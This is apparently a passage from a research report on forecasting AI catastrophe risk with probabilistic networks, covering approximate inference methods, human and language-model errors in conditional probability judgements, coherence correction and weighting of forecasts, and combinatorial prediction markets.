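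Loopy propagation became popular because it worked extremely well for correcting errors in digital messages, where a program only needs to decide whether each digit is a 0 or a 1. Murphy and colleagues cite a proof that in a network with a single loop, the method puts the probability of every yes-or-no event in the loop on the correct side of 50%, even if the figure is wrong. This is little help to someone estimating the probability of a catastrophe, who already expects a figure below 50% and wants to know whether it is 1% or 5%.

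To see how the method performs more widely, Murphy and colleagues compared it with exact calculation on four networks:

| Network | Content | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PYRAMID | Artificial layers, as in image analysis | Settled after 10.2 rounds on average |
| toyQMR | Artificial diseases and symptoms | Settled after 8.65 rounds on average |
| ALARM | Monitoring of intensive-care patients | Settled after 14.55 rounds on average |
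| QMR-DT | About 600 diseases and 4,000 findings | Never settled in four cases |

The method's probabilities closely tracked the exact ones where it settled. The study shows the errors in scatter plots but doesn't give their average size. In the QMR-DT network, the probabilities of nearly all the diseases alternated between two very different values, and the correct value wasn't always between them. Averaging the two gave very poor results. Blending each message with the previous one made three of the four cases settle, but some of the probabilities were badly wrong.

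The oscillation was due to low starting probabilities rather than the network's size. Diseases in QMR-DT typically have a starting probability of about 1 in 1,000. When Murphy and colleagues replaced these with random values between 0 and 1, all four cases settled close to the exact answers. When they gave the small artificial network low starting probabilities, it began to oscillate too. Weak links between diseases and symptoms could have the same effect. Loopy propagation is a poor choice for a network that tries to infer rare and hidden AI failures from visible warning signs, because such a network would closely resemble QMR-DT.

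### Simulating rare catastrophes

Forward simulation, the method Marx used, has neither of these faults. It draws every event after its causes, so update order isn't an issue and evidence can't circulate. Its weakness is noise. If a network gives catastrophe a 0.25% chance, 10,000 runs will produce about 25 catastrophes, and chance alone will typically move that count by about five. The relative error is

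√[(1 − p) / (n × p)]

where p is the probability and n is the number of runs. Here it comes to 20%, so an estimate anywhere from 0.15% to 0.35% would be unsurprising. Cutting the error to 2% takes a million runs.

Comparisons between policies need even more runs. Suppose a policy lowers the risk from 0.25% to 0.20%. On average, 10,000 runs of each version would produce 25 catastrophes without the policy and 20 with it, but in about one such comparison in five, the policy would appear to *increase* the risk. Using the same random numbers for both versions reduces this noise, because they then share most of the random variation.

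Maps of pathways are imprecise for the same reason. To estimate what share of catastrophes follow a particular incident, the analyst can use only the runs that end in catastrophe. If the incident precedes catastrophe in 10 of 25 such runs, the estimate is 40%, give or take about 10 percentage points. A longer route that accounts for one catastrophe in 50 would probably not appear in any of the 25.

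Gibbs sampling needs even more computing time because successive scenarios are nearly identical. In the example with the 99% and 0.1% answers, the program would spend about 1,000 updates at a time in the scenario where neither event happens. Ten thousand updates would contain only about nine separate periods in which both happen, so they would provide far less information than 10,000 independent runs.

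Analysts can concentrate on the relevant cases with likelihood weighting, which fixes the observed events and weights each run by how probable it makes them. Murphy and colleagues found that estimates from 200 weighted runs on the ALARM network matched the exact answers only loosely, while those from 1,000 runs were considerably closer. *Mean Field Inference in Dependency Networks*, by Lowd and Shamaei, replaces random draws with a fixed calculation and reports accuracy similar to Gibbs sampling on 12 data sets. But mean-field methods approximate the joint distribution by treating events as independent, so they are unsuitable for estimating the chance that several safeguards fail together.

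### Checking the result

A good way to test whether a Gibbs sampler's inputs are compatible is to change the update order. Kuo and Wang (2024) show in *The Gibbs Sampler Revisited from the Perspective of Conditional Modeling* that with two sets of conditionals, the two orders lead to the same distribution only if the inputs are compatible. Choi and colleagues mostly update in random order, which gives a single answer and so hides the conflict. The 1968 cross-impact program also drew its events in random order, which hid a similar problem.

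In the theft example, both orders give 39.0% for A and 31.7% for B, and the conflict appears only in the joint probability. Kuo and Wang (2017), in *Pseudo-Gibbs sampler for discrete conditional distributions*, prove that orders that follow the same cycle, such as A-B-C and B-C-A, always agree on the probabilities of single events. With three or more events, the analyst should therefore also try a different cycle, such as A-C-B, and compare the probabilities of whole routes.

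Another test is to use the finished model to recalculate the probabilities the expert originally gave. If the expert said 80% and the model implies 62%, the analyst should report both figures and ask the expert about the difference. This test works for any method, including those that fit the nearest coherent distribution.

Exact enumeration is the best check on an approximate method. If the full network is too large, the analyst can cut it down to 15 or 20 events, keep the low probabilities and the loops, and run both methods on the smaller version. The low probabilities matter because the approximation worked well on Murphy and colleagues' small network until they lowered the probabilities. Enumeration takes this little memory only when the conditional probabilities already define a joint distribution. Finding a distribution that fits conflicting answers takes far more, as Roponen and Salo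 found.

A simulated probability should also come with the number of runs and the number of catastrophes in them. If 1,000 runs produce none, the risk could still be as high as about 0.3%. The margin of error covers only random variation between runs. If the forecaster is unsure whether a key conditional probability is 1% or 10%, the analyst should run the model with both values, because that doubt will usually matter far more than the sampling error.

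## Experiments on whether people and language models give coherent conditionals

A forecasting network runs on estimates from people or language models, so its results depend on how well they can judge linked events. Psychologists have studied this in people since the 1970s, and computer scientists now run similar tests on language models. People often break the rules of probability, especially when one event seems to cause another. The best recent models are far more coherent on well-defined problems, but forecasts of real events still contain large contradictions.

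### Adding a cause can make an outcome seem likelier

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called violations of this rule the conjunction fallacy. Their best-known problem describes Linda, a 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. Training in statistics helped, but 36% of a group of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the error.

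A pathway to catastrophe relies on causes rather than on a stereotype, as Linda's case does. Tversky and Kahneman tested the effect of adding a cause in 1982, when they asked 245 students and 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul about events that might happen in 1983. Most of the conference group were professional analysts. Each person saw either an outcome alone or the same outcome with a possible cause.

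| Group | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and relations are suspended: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

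The percentages are geometric means. No individual forecaster gave contradictory answers, because nobody saw both versions. A panel that sees only a detailed scenario could make the same error, and checking each member's answers for coherence would not reveal it.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely the outcome is if the cause occurs, and that this higher number pulls up their estimate for both. Another of their experiments supports the idea that the link between cause and outcome matters. When they asked about a randomly chosen man, 58% of students thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men, the error rate fell to 29%. An analyst can avoid the problem by asking separately for the chance of an invasion and the chance of a diplomatic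 break given an invasion, then multiplying, but this only helps if people can judge the conditional probability.

### Confusing a conditional with its reverse

In 1982 the physician David Eddy described an informal survey about breast cancer screening. In its example, a woman has a 1% chance of cancer before taking a test that detects 79% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. After a positive result, her chance of cancer is about 8%, but roughly 95 of 100 doctors put it near 75%. They seem to have confused the chance of cancer given a positive test with the chance of a positive test given cancer.

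Forecasters could make the same mistake with warning signs. In the R, I, C example, someone who pictures a catastrophe and notices that an incident usually comes first might put the chance of catastrophe given an incident at 78% instead of 10%.

People make this error less often when probabilities are expressed as counts. In 1998 Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave diagnostic problems to 48 doctors, who reached the correct answer 10% of the time when the problems used percentages and 46% when they used numbers of patients. The screening problem can be restated the same way. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of those 10 test positive, but so do 95 of the other 990, so most positive results clearly come from women without cancer. A forecaster can likewise imagine 1,000 futures and sort them by whether an incident occurs and whether a catastrophe occurs.

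People also tend to give a higher probability when a question runs from cause to effect than when it runs from effect to cause. In a 1980 study, Tversky and Kahneman asked 165 people to compare the chance that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does with the chance that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. If blue eyes are equally common in both generations, the two chances are equal by Bayes' rule. Only 75 people said they were equal, while 69 said the daughter's chance was higher and 21 said the mother's was. If people fill in a cross-impact matrix by judging every pair of events in both directions, this tendency will produce contradictions.

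Moskowitz and Sarin (1983), in *Improving the Consistency of Conditional Probability Assessments for Forecasting and Decision Making*, found that a table of joint probabilities significantly reduced the number of inconsistent answers. The table helps because it lets a forecaster see how often two events would occur together and whether the remaining cells still make sense.

Moskowitz and Sarin also concluded that forecasters need to judge only marginals and pairwise conditionals, because these leave little room for the higher-order probabilities to vary. This isn't always true. In the earlier example of a capability jump and a collapse of oversight, the pairwise answers allowed the risk to take almost any value.

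### The choice of branches

The choice of branches in a tree can distort the forecasts people then give. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and one for all other problems. Other groups saw a version with three of the named branches removed. Those causes now fell under "all other problems", so the share given to that branch should have risen by the total the full-tree group had given to the three removed branches.

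| Branches removed | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" if people had allowed for the removed branches | "Other" in the shortened tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine faults | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |

People gave most of the missing probability to the branches they could still see. Professional mechanics made the same error. Splitting one branch into two made that kind of fault seem more important.

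Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results in 1994 with support theory, which holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a level of support, s, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Listing the ways an event could happen usually raises the probability people give it. In one experiment, students put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58%. Another group judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers summed to 73%, which was closer to the true figure of 92%. But judging unnatural causes separately also raised their total, from 32% to 53%, when the true figure was 8%.

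Suppose "AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" has a support of 19, which gives a 5% chance of catastrophe. This chance can change even if the forecaster learns nothing new. It rises to 8.7% if the tree instead names an AI takeover, an engineered pandemic and an AI-triggered war, each with a support of 0.6. It falls to 3.2% if the tree keeps catastrophe as one branch but lists several ways of avoiding it, raising their total support to 30.

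In 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues found that listing unusual examples of an event can lower estimates of its probability rather than raise them, apparently because people concentrate on the weak examples and neglect the typical ones. A tree that illustrates AI catastrophe with strange scenarios could therefore make catastrophe seem less likely.

The choice of branches in a catastrophe tree therefore influences the estimate. A tree with eight routes to disaster and one branch labelled "things go well" will probably raise it. If a tree lists only a few routes and an "other" branch, forecasters will probably give too little weight to the routes it leaves out. Analysts should ask for the overall probability before showing the tree, and describe good and bad outcomes in similar detail. They could also randomly split forecasters into two groups and give each group a different tree for the same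 outcome. The difference between the groups' totals would show how much the branches matter, though not which total is right.

### The probability-plus-noise account

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts argued in 2014 that many apparent biases come from random error in otherwise sound reasoning. In their theory, people estimate the probability of an event by counting how many remembered cases include it. They misread each case with probability d, so the average answer is

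(1 − 2d) × P(A) + d

This pulls answers towards 50%. For conditionals, people divide the number of cases that seem to include both events by the number that seem to include the condition. If a forecaster's memory matches the R, I, C example and d is 5%, their answers would average as follows.

| Question | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| P(C) | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| P(I and C) | 2.6% | 7.3% |
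| P(C given I) | 10% | 12.9% |
| Relative risk of C given I | 3.0 | 1.6 |

The noise more than doubles the estimated risk of catastrophe. It also makes an incident look much less informative, because it raises the small marginal probability of catastrophe proportionally more than the probability given an incident. The averages for C and for "I and C" are so close that random variation would often make the conjunction seem more likely.

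The theory also predicts which rules people will follow on average. Probability theory requires each of these expressions to equal zero:

| Expression | Average with noise |
|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 |
| P(A given B) × P(B) − P(B given A) × P(A) | 0 |
| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) | d |

The errors cancel in the first two rows, but one error remains in the last. When Costello and Watts asked students about everyday events such as the weather, the first expression averaged close to zero, while expressions like the last were clearly positive. In their experiments on conditional probabilities, published in 2016, people also followed the noise-cancelling rules on average.

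If heuristics cause the errors, asking the same question again will repeat them. The analyst has to change the question, for instance by using counts, separating causes from effects or restoring the missing branches. If noise causes them, the analyst should collect many independent answers, average them and then reverse the pull towards 50%:

corrected probability = (average answer − d) / (1 − 2d)

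Averaging alone would leave the estimated risk of catastrophe at 8.0%. The correction brings it back to 3.3%, but only if the analyst knows d precisely. If the estimate of d were 7% instead of 5%, the corrected figure would be 1.2%.

Noise explains the pattern of average answers to familiar questions better than a simple list of biases does. It doesn't explain why removing a branch from a fault tree changes what people think is wrong with a car. If noise is equal in every question, it also can't explain why the conjunction in the Istanbul experiment seemed likelier than its parts on average. Costello and Watts allow for more noise in judgements of conjunctions, which could produce that result. But their account assumes that people draw on remembered cases, and there has been no AI catastrophe to remember. Analysts forecasting one should therefore use the remedies for both noise and bias.

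### Consistency tests for language models

An early study, Zhu and Griffiths's *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), reported that language models deviated from probability theory in systematic ways that resembled human errors. The models' repeated judgements of the same event varied most near the middle of the probability scale and least near the ends, as people's do.

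In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues built ten tests for models that forecast real events. They asked each question separately and counted a failure when the contradiction was at least as serious as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. The table shows how often o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed three tests of conditionals and one simpler test. The first rate is for questions from forecasting sites, and the second is for questions based on news articles.

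| Rule | Failures by o1-mini | Correlation with forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| The same rule for a chain of three events | 30%, 54% | 0.78, 0.75 |
| P(A) = the weighted average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B) | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |

The last column compares different forecasters. A correlation near 1 means that forecasters who contradicted themselves more also had worse Brier scores (the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes). Multiplying conditionals was a good test of accuracy, but averaging them was not. This may be partly because, as Paleka and colleagues point out, a forecaster can pass the last two tests by answering 50% to everything. Those answers fail the first test because 50% × 50% is 25%. The sample of forecasters was small, and some of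 the correlation reflects better models being both more consistent and more accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a similar relationship in 15 models that forecast stock returns. More coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although the models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Andrews and Sarkar measured how much the answers would have to change to become coherent. On average, the largest change any one answer needed was 0.2 percentage points for the most coherent model and 20 points for the least. When they added questions about two stocks together, the contradictions grew even in the most coherent model. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the contradictions tenfold.

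Much of the incoherence comes from asking questions in separate sessions. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three models on 30 sets of related questions about future events. With separate chats, more than half of the sets were incoherent in nearly every combination of model and rule. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one set in 30 for Gemma 4. But if a model answers all of a forecasting network's questions in one conversation, it can make its later answers fit a bad first answer, which removes the contradictions without improving the forecasts.

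*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven newer models with separate questions. Each problem gave a model some records, such as a news source's history of accurate and false reports. In that example, the model estimated the chance that a claim was true, the chance that the source was careful, and the chance that the claim was true if the source was careful and if it was not. The first estimate should equal the average of the two conditional estimates, weighted by the chance of each condition. It differed from that average by a mean of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

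Potash also separated noise from lasting contradictions by rewording the questions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average, but GLM's mostly changed with the wording, while many of Gemini's persisted. Averaging repeated answers would help GLM much more than Gemini. So the dispute about human judgement also matters for language models, and the answer can differ between models.

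Real forecasts can be much less consistent than these results suggest. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1, a 2025 model with access to web search, about real future events. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%. When the questions divided the future into three or more outcomes, the total was typically off by about 47 points. Part of the difference is probably because Potash's records contain the evidence each answer needs, while a separate web search for each question can turn up different evidence.

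Good results on textbook problems are even less reassuring. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that five models broke the conjunction rule in only 0–10% of cases. But *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) found that a model called Jev answered the original version of a Linda-style problem correctly in all 500 trials and an edited version incorrectly in all 500. Jev had probably learned the answer to a famous puzzle without learning to apply the rule elsewhere. Tests of models for use in a catastrophe network should therefore use new questions about the events in that network.

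### Accuracy of conditional forecasts

GPT-6.1 Sol was the most coherent model in Potash's tests, but its average error against the true probabilities was about four times as large as its average inconsistency. Within each model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors, so a contradiction is a useful warning, though a lack of contradictions is much weaker evidence that a forecast is right.

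The accuracy of conditional forecasts is hard to measure because only one course of events can be observed. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes forecasts whose conditions can be observed from counterfactual ones. If a treaty is never signed, nobody can score a forecast of what would have happened if it had been.

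Some evidence suggests that conditionals help people estimate ordinary probabilities. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) reports that probabilities calculated from conditional judgements were more accurate than direct estimates, and more stable when people answered the questionnaire again. According to the study, the calculation reduced random errors and overly extreme answers. This partly answers the question Gordon left open two years earlier, but it doesn't show that the benefit extends to rare events decades away.

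The type of calculation also affects the size of the final error. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* gives a formula for how random errors in the separate judgements affect the result. For example, averaging two equally weighted conditionals with independent errors of 10 percentage points reduces the error to about 7 points. Multiplying can increase the error. If a forecaster overestimates the probability of each of five steps by 20%, the product will be about 2.5 times the correct value.

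Real history happens only once, but a simulated world can be replayed to measure conditional probabilities. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused eight games of FreeCiv, a strategy game in which civilizations compete, and replayed each one 1,000 times. They asked 24 language models for forecasts, revealed one fact about what happened next and asked again. The correct conditional probability was the share of replays in which the outcome occurred, counting only replays in which the fact was true.

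When the fact should have made a clear difference, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86–94% of the time. But they often moved them by the wrong amount, and only 7 of the 24 models became more accurate overall. Their typical error after the update was about 34 percentage points. If they had ignored the fact and forecast the average rate from other games, the error would have been about 25 points. If they had ignored the fact and forecast the correct unconditional probability, it would have been about 12, so much of the error came from bad starting estimates rather than from the updates.

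The models did better when asked about an intervention with a well-understood effect. Lee and colleagues described a simulated epidemic and asked how many people would catch the disease if a quarter, half or nine-tenths of the population were vaccinated. All 23 models in the comparison beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. But epidemics follow equations that probably appear many times in the models' training data, and no comparable equations exist for the effects of a treaty on AI.

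In a simulated city, all 24 models overestimated rare events, giving average forecasts of between 5% and 30% for events whose true probabilities averaged 1.5%. More capable models overestimated less, and Lee and colleagues used the lowest reasoning settings available for most of them, so the same models might do better at higher settings. At the settings tested, a network built from their answers would probably start with a risk of catastrophe several times too high.

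## Whether enforcing coherence makes forecasts more accurate

People and language models often contradict themselves, so an analyst might make their answers coherent before building a network from them. A theorem guarantees that a suitable adjustment improves the overall score, whatever the outcome. But the guaranteed improvement can be tiny, and some answers may not improve, so the case for correcting forecasts also depends on how well such corrections have worked in practice.

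### The dominance theorem

A scoring rule assigns a forecast a penalty based on the outcome. The Brier rule squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This rule is "proper", which means that forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they state the probability they believe. A rule that used the unsquared gap wouldn't be proper, because someone who believes 60% would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying 60% but only 0.40 for saying 100%.

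Bruno de Finetti showed that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a lower total Brier penalty in every possible outcome. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves this for every continuous proper scoring rule. It also proves the converse, that no other set can do at least as well as a coherent one in every outcome. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) describes later proofs that need weaker assumptions, for instance about how the penalties for individual forecasts combine.

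Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that governments will sign an AI treaty and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that they won't. Enforcing coherence changes these to 60% and 40%, the nearest pair that adds up to 100%.

| | Penalty for 70% and 50% | Penalty for 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty signed | 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 |
| No treaty | 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

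On a graph with one forecast on each axis, the two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs form the line between them. The Brier penalty is the squared distance from the pair of forecasts to the actual outcome. Moving the pair to the nearest point on the line brings it closer to both outcomes, so whichever occurs, the penalty falls by at least the squared distance moved, which here is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

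The theorem compares a set of answers only with the corrected version of those answers. If a treaty never had more than a 5% chance, a corrected forecast of 60% is still far too high. A second forecaster who said 6% for a treaty and 96% for no treaty would also be incoherent, but if there were no treaty, their penalty would be 0.005, compared with 0.72 for the first forecaster's corrected answers. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme example of a coherent forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%.

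The guarantee also doesn't cover each answer separately. If governments sign the treaty, the original 70% was more accurate than the corrected 60%, and all of the improvement comes from lowering the other answer. This matters to an analyst who asked several related questions but needs only one of the answers.

For rare events, the result also depends heavily on the scoring rule. Suppose someone puts human extinction at 2% and the death of at least a tenth of humanity at 0.1%. Extinction would include the lesser disaster, so it can't be more likely. The nearest coherent forecast is 1.05% for both under the Brier rule. It is 0.45% for both under the logarithmic rule, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Each correction is sure to improve the score under its own rule, so the theorem doesn't determine which figure to publish. Although the first forecast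 was 20 times the second, the guaranteed Brier improvement is only 0.00018, about a hundredth of the improvement in the treaty example.

Conditional forecasts add another difficulty because Predd and colleagues' proof is for unconditional probabilities. The average of two coherent sets of unconditional probabilities is also coherent, but averaging can break coherence once conditionals are included. Suppose one expert gives an incident a 10% chance and catastrophe a 50% chance if it happens, while another gives 50% and 10%. Both put the chance of an incident followed by catastrophe at 5%. Averaging their answers gives 30% for an incident, 30% for catastrophe given an incident, and 5% for both, but the first two figures imply 9% for both. An analyst can avoid this by averaging the chance of an incident and the chance of both events, then dividing the second average by the first, which gives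 a 16.7% chance of catastrophe given an incident.

### Finding the nearest coherent set

Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed making a whole panel's forecasts coherent by changing them as little as possible, which they called the coherent approximation principle. Like SMIC in the 1970s, the method minimises the sum of the squared changes. It also lets experts skip questions. Simple averages can contradict each other when experts answer different questions, even if each expert's forecasts are coherent.

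An exact correction is impractical for large sets of questions because it requires the program to consider every combination of events. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, made the task manageable by correcting a few answers at a time:

1. Average the answers to any question that several people answered, and give that average more weight if more people answered.
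2. Divide the questions into small overlapping groups, such as "A", "B" and "both A and B".
3. Replace the answers in the first group with the nearest coherent ones, then do the same for the next group, starting from the revised answers.
4. Go through all the groups repeatedly until the answers stop changing.

One invented panel member in the paper gives A a 95% chance, B zero, and both together 60%. The nearest coherent answers are 95%, 30% and 30%. The program has no information about whether the zero or the 60% was the mistake, so it moves both to their midpoint, and B now has a 30% chance even though this person ruled it out.

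Each step lowers the total Brier penalty or leaves it unchanged, whichever events occur. On the largest data set, with 1,598 distinct events, the program took about 10 seconds on a computer of the time, while an earlier method took hours. The drawback is that answers can be coherent within every small group and still fit no joint distribution, as with the three companies that each had a 50% chance of being first. Even if the whole set is coherent, the analyst usually still has to report a range or choose one distribution, such as the one with maximum entropy.

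### Results from corrected forecasts

Predd and colleagues tried the method on five sets of forecasts by students, basketball fans and homeowners. Each of the 160 participants judged 34 events, 24 of which were combinations such as "A and B" or "A or not B". The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Subject | Original answers | Each person corrected | Plain average of the panel | Panel corrected together |
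|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices, 2000 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| The economy, 2001 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| First basketball game | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Second basketball game | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston housing and pollution | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Correcting each person's answers for coherence lowered the score by 9–19%, where lower is better. The theorem already guaranteed some improvement, so the new finding is its size. Answering 50% to everything would score 0.25, and the corrected individuals still did worse than that on the share-price and Houston sets. In four of the five sets, averaging the panel's answers helped more than correcting each member's separately. Correcting the whole panel together improved on the plain average by 3–14%.

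Predd and colleagues also measured the gap between the average forecast for events that happened and the average for events that didn't, which the theorem doesn't cover. Correcting individuals' forecasts raised this gap in all five sets, including from 0.129 to 0.210 in the Houston study. The corrected forecasts therefore separated events that happened from those that didn't better, which is stronger evidence than the fall in the Brier score. A follow-up, *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), reports accuracy gains competitive with those of rival methods, again with experts free to choose their questions.

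Enforcing coherence looks less useful for language models. Yuan and colleagues took questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test, and had a model write related questions for each one, including its opposite and a chain of stricter and looser versions. GPT-5.1 answered them all separately. Moving the answers to the nearest coherent set improved the Brier score on the original questions by 2.8%, while averaging ten runs of the forecaster improved it by 6.6%.

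The paper's own method, which did best, trained a small language model to read all the related answers and the reasoning behind them, then revise the forecasts. This improved the score by 9.3%, although some contradictions remained. Without the reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%, about the same as from the purely mathematical correction. A model without this training, when asked to reconcile the answers, removed every contradiction but made the score 4% worse. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using the evidence behind conflicting answers, and contradictions seem useful mainly as a sign that some of that evidence should be re-examined.

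Correction also helps more when the contradictions are larger. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) tested it on 1,770 forecasts assembled from the answers of several language-model agents. Correction improved the Brier score by 0.018 on average, by 0.054 in the quarter of forecasts with the largest contradictions, and by too little to measure in the half with the smallest.

### Giving coherent forecasters more weight

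An analyst can also use incoherence to decide whom to trust. The usual measure, written ι, is the distance between a person's answers and their nearest coherent set: square each change, add the squares and take the square root. One common formula gives each person the weight

weight = e^(−β × ι)

where β controls how heavily contradictions count. Suppose three people give an event 10%, 20% and 60%, and their incoherence scores are 0, 0.1 and 0.3. With β at 10, their weights are 1, 0.37 and 0.05, and the forecast is 14% instead of the plain average of 30%.

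Unlike correction, weighting comes with no guarantee, so experiments matter more. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011), Wang and colleagues analysed nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. Weighting people by their likely credibility made the results significantly more accurate than correcting the forecasts without weights. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski and colleagues combined correction with weighting and improved accuracy by up to 30% over a plain average.

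Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalysed Karvetski's data in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* to find out why weighting works. In those experiments, 58 students judged four related statements on each of 60 topics, such as whether Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, whether Buzz Aldrin was, and whether one of the two was. Collins and colleagues corrected everyone's answers first, so that any further gain would come from the weights. In the best case, weighting cut the average error by 21.4%.

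Weighting helped most when the related statements were far apart in the questionnaire. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will answer consistently an hour later, while someone who is guessing will probably have forgotten the earlier numbers. When the statements came one after another, guessers could make their answers consistent, so coherence was a weaker sign of knowledge. Even with long gaps, people who are confidently wrong can be perfectly coherent, and so can people who answer 50% whenever they don't know.

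Coherence on one topic was a weak predictor of accuracy on another. When Collins and colleagues weighted each person by their coherence on the other 59 topics, the gains in accuracy were small and unreliable. This makes it harder to pick good forecasters by testing their coherence beforehand. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) presents a questionnaire for that purpose and cites recent evidence that more coherent forecasts tend to be more accurate. Both findings can hold if coherence reflects some general skill as well as knowledge of the particular subject, because a separate test would miss the subject knowledge.

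Collins and colleagues also applied weighting to conditional probabilities, using data from 2,858 people who had judged the species of turtles on an imaginary island from their genes. This was usually more accurate than equal weighting, though very strong weights sometimes reduced the benefit. But unlike forecasters of AI catastrophe, the participants were given enough probabilities to calculate the rest with Bayes' rule, so any answers coherent with those probabilities were also correct.

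### Markets that keep one joint distribution

A combinatorial prediction market prevents contradictions instead of repairing them. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) proposed letting traders bet on combinations of events, with every bet updating a single joint distribution. A trader who disagrees with a probability, conditional or not, changes it by betting, and the market's software recalculates the others.

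An ordinary market would struggle with this many possible bets, because most would never attract both a buyer and a seller. Hanson's solution was an automated market maker that always accepts a trade. Each trader replaces the current forecast with a new one, and is later paid the difference between the two forecasts' scores. Under the logarithmic rule, the payment is

b × ln(new probability / old probability)

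using the probabilities given to whatever actually happened. The constant b sets the size of the stakes. With one trader, the arrangement works like a scoring rule that rewards honest forecasting, and with many it works like a market.

Suppose the market holds the R, I, C distribution, b is 100 points, and a trader raises the chance of catastrophe given an incident from 10% to 20%. There are three possible results:

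- An incident and a catastrophe both happen, and the trader gains 69 points.
- An incident happens without a catastrophe, and the trader loses 12.
- No incident happens, and the trader neither gains nor loses.

The chance of an incident stays at 26%, but the chance of catastrophe rises from 3.34% to 5.94%, and the chance of catastrophe given rapid progress rises from 5.5% to 10.5%. The program makes these changes automatically, so the published numbers never contradict each other.

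A trader who believes the 20% figure expects to gain 4.4 points if there is an incident, or about 1.2 points given the 74% chance that there isn't one. If the chance of an incident were only 1%, the expected gain would be 0.04 points. Traders therefore have the least reason to correct forecasts that depend on unlikely events, which are common in a map of catastrophes.

The program also has to keep track of the joint distribution. A market with 100 yes-or-no questions has about 10³⁰ scenarios, far too many to store. Sun, Hanson and colleagues, in *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, therefore represent the distribution as a Bayesian network. They have to update traders' assets efficiently as well as the probabilities, because what a trader can afford to lose depends on how their earlier bets would turn out. Hanson writes in *Announcing*,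 his blog post on the launch of SciCast, that exact calculation is efficient in networks shaped nearly like trees. Each link between distant events makes the network less like a tree, so the market can't allow every link that traders might want.

Hanson's team built two such markets with money from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* compares the first market with the plans for the second (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2013).

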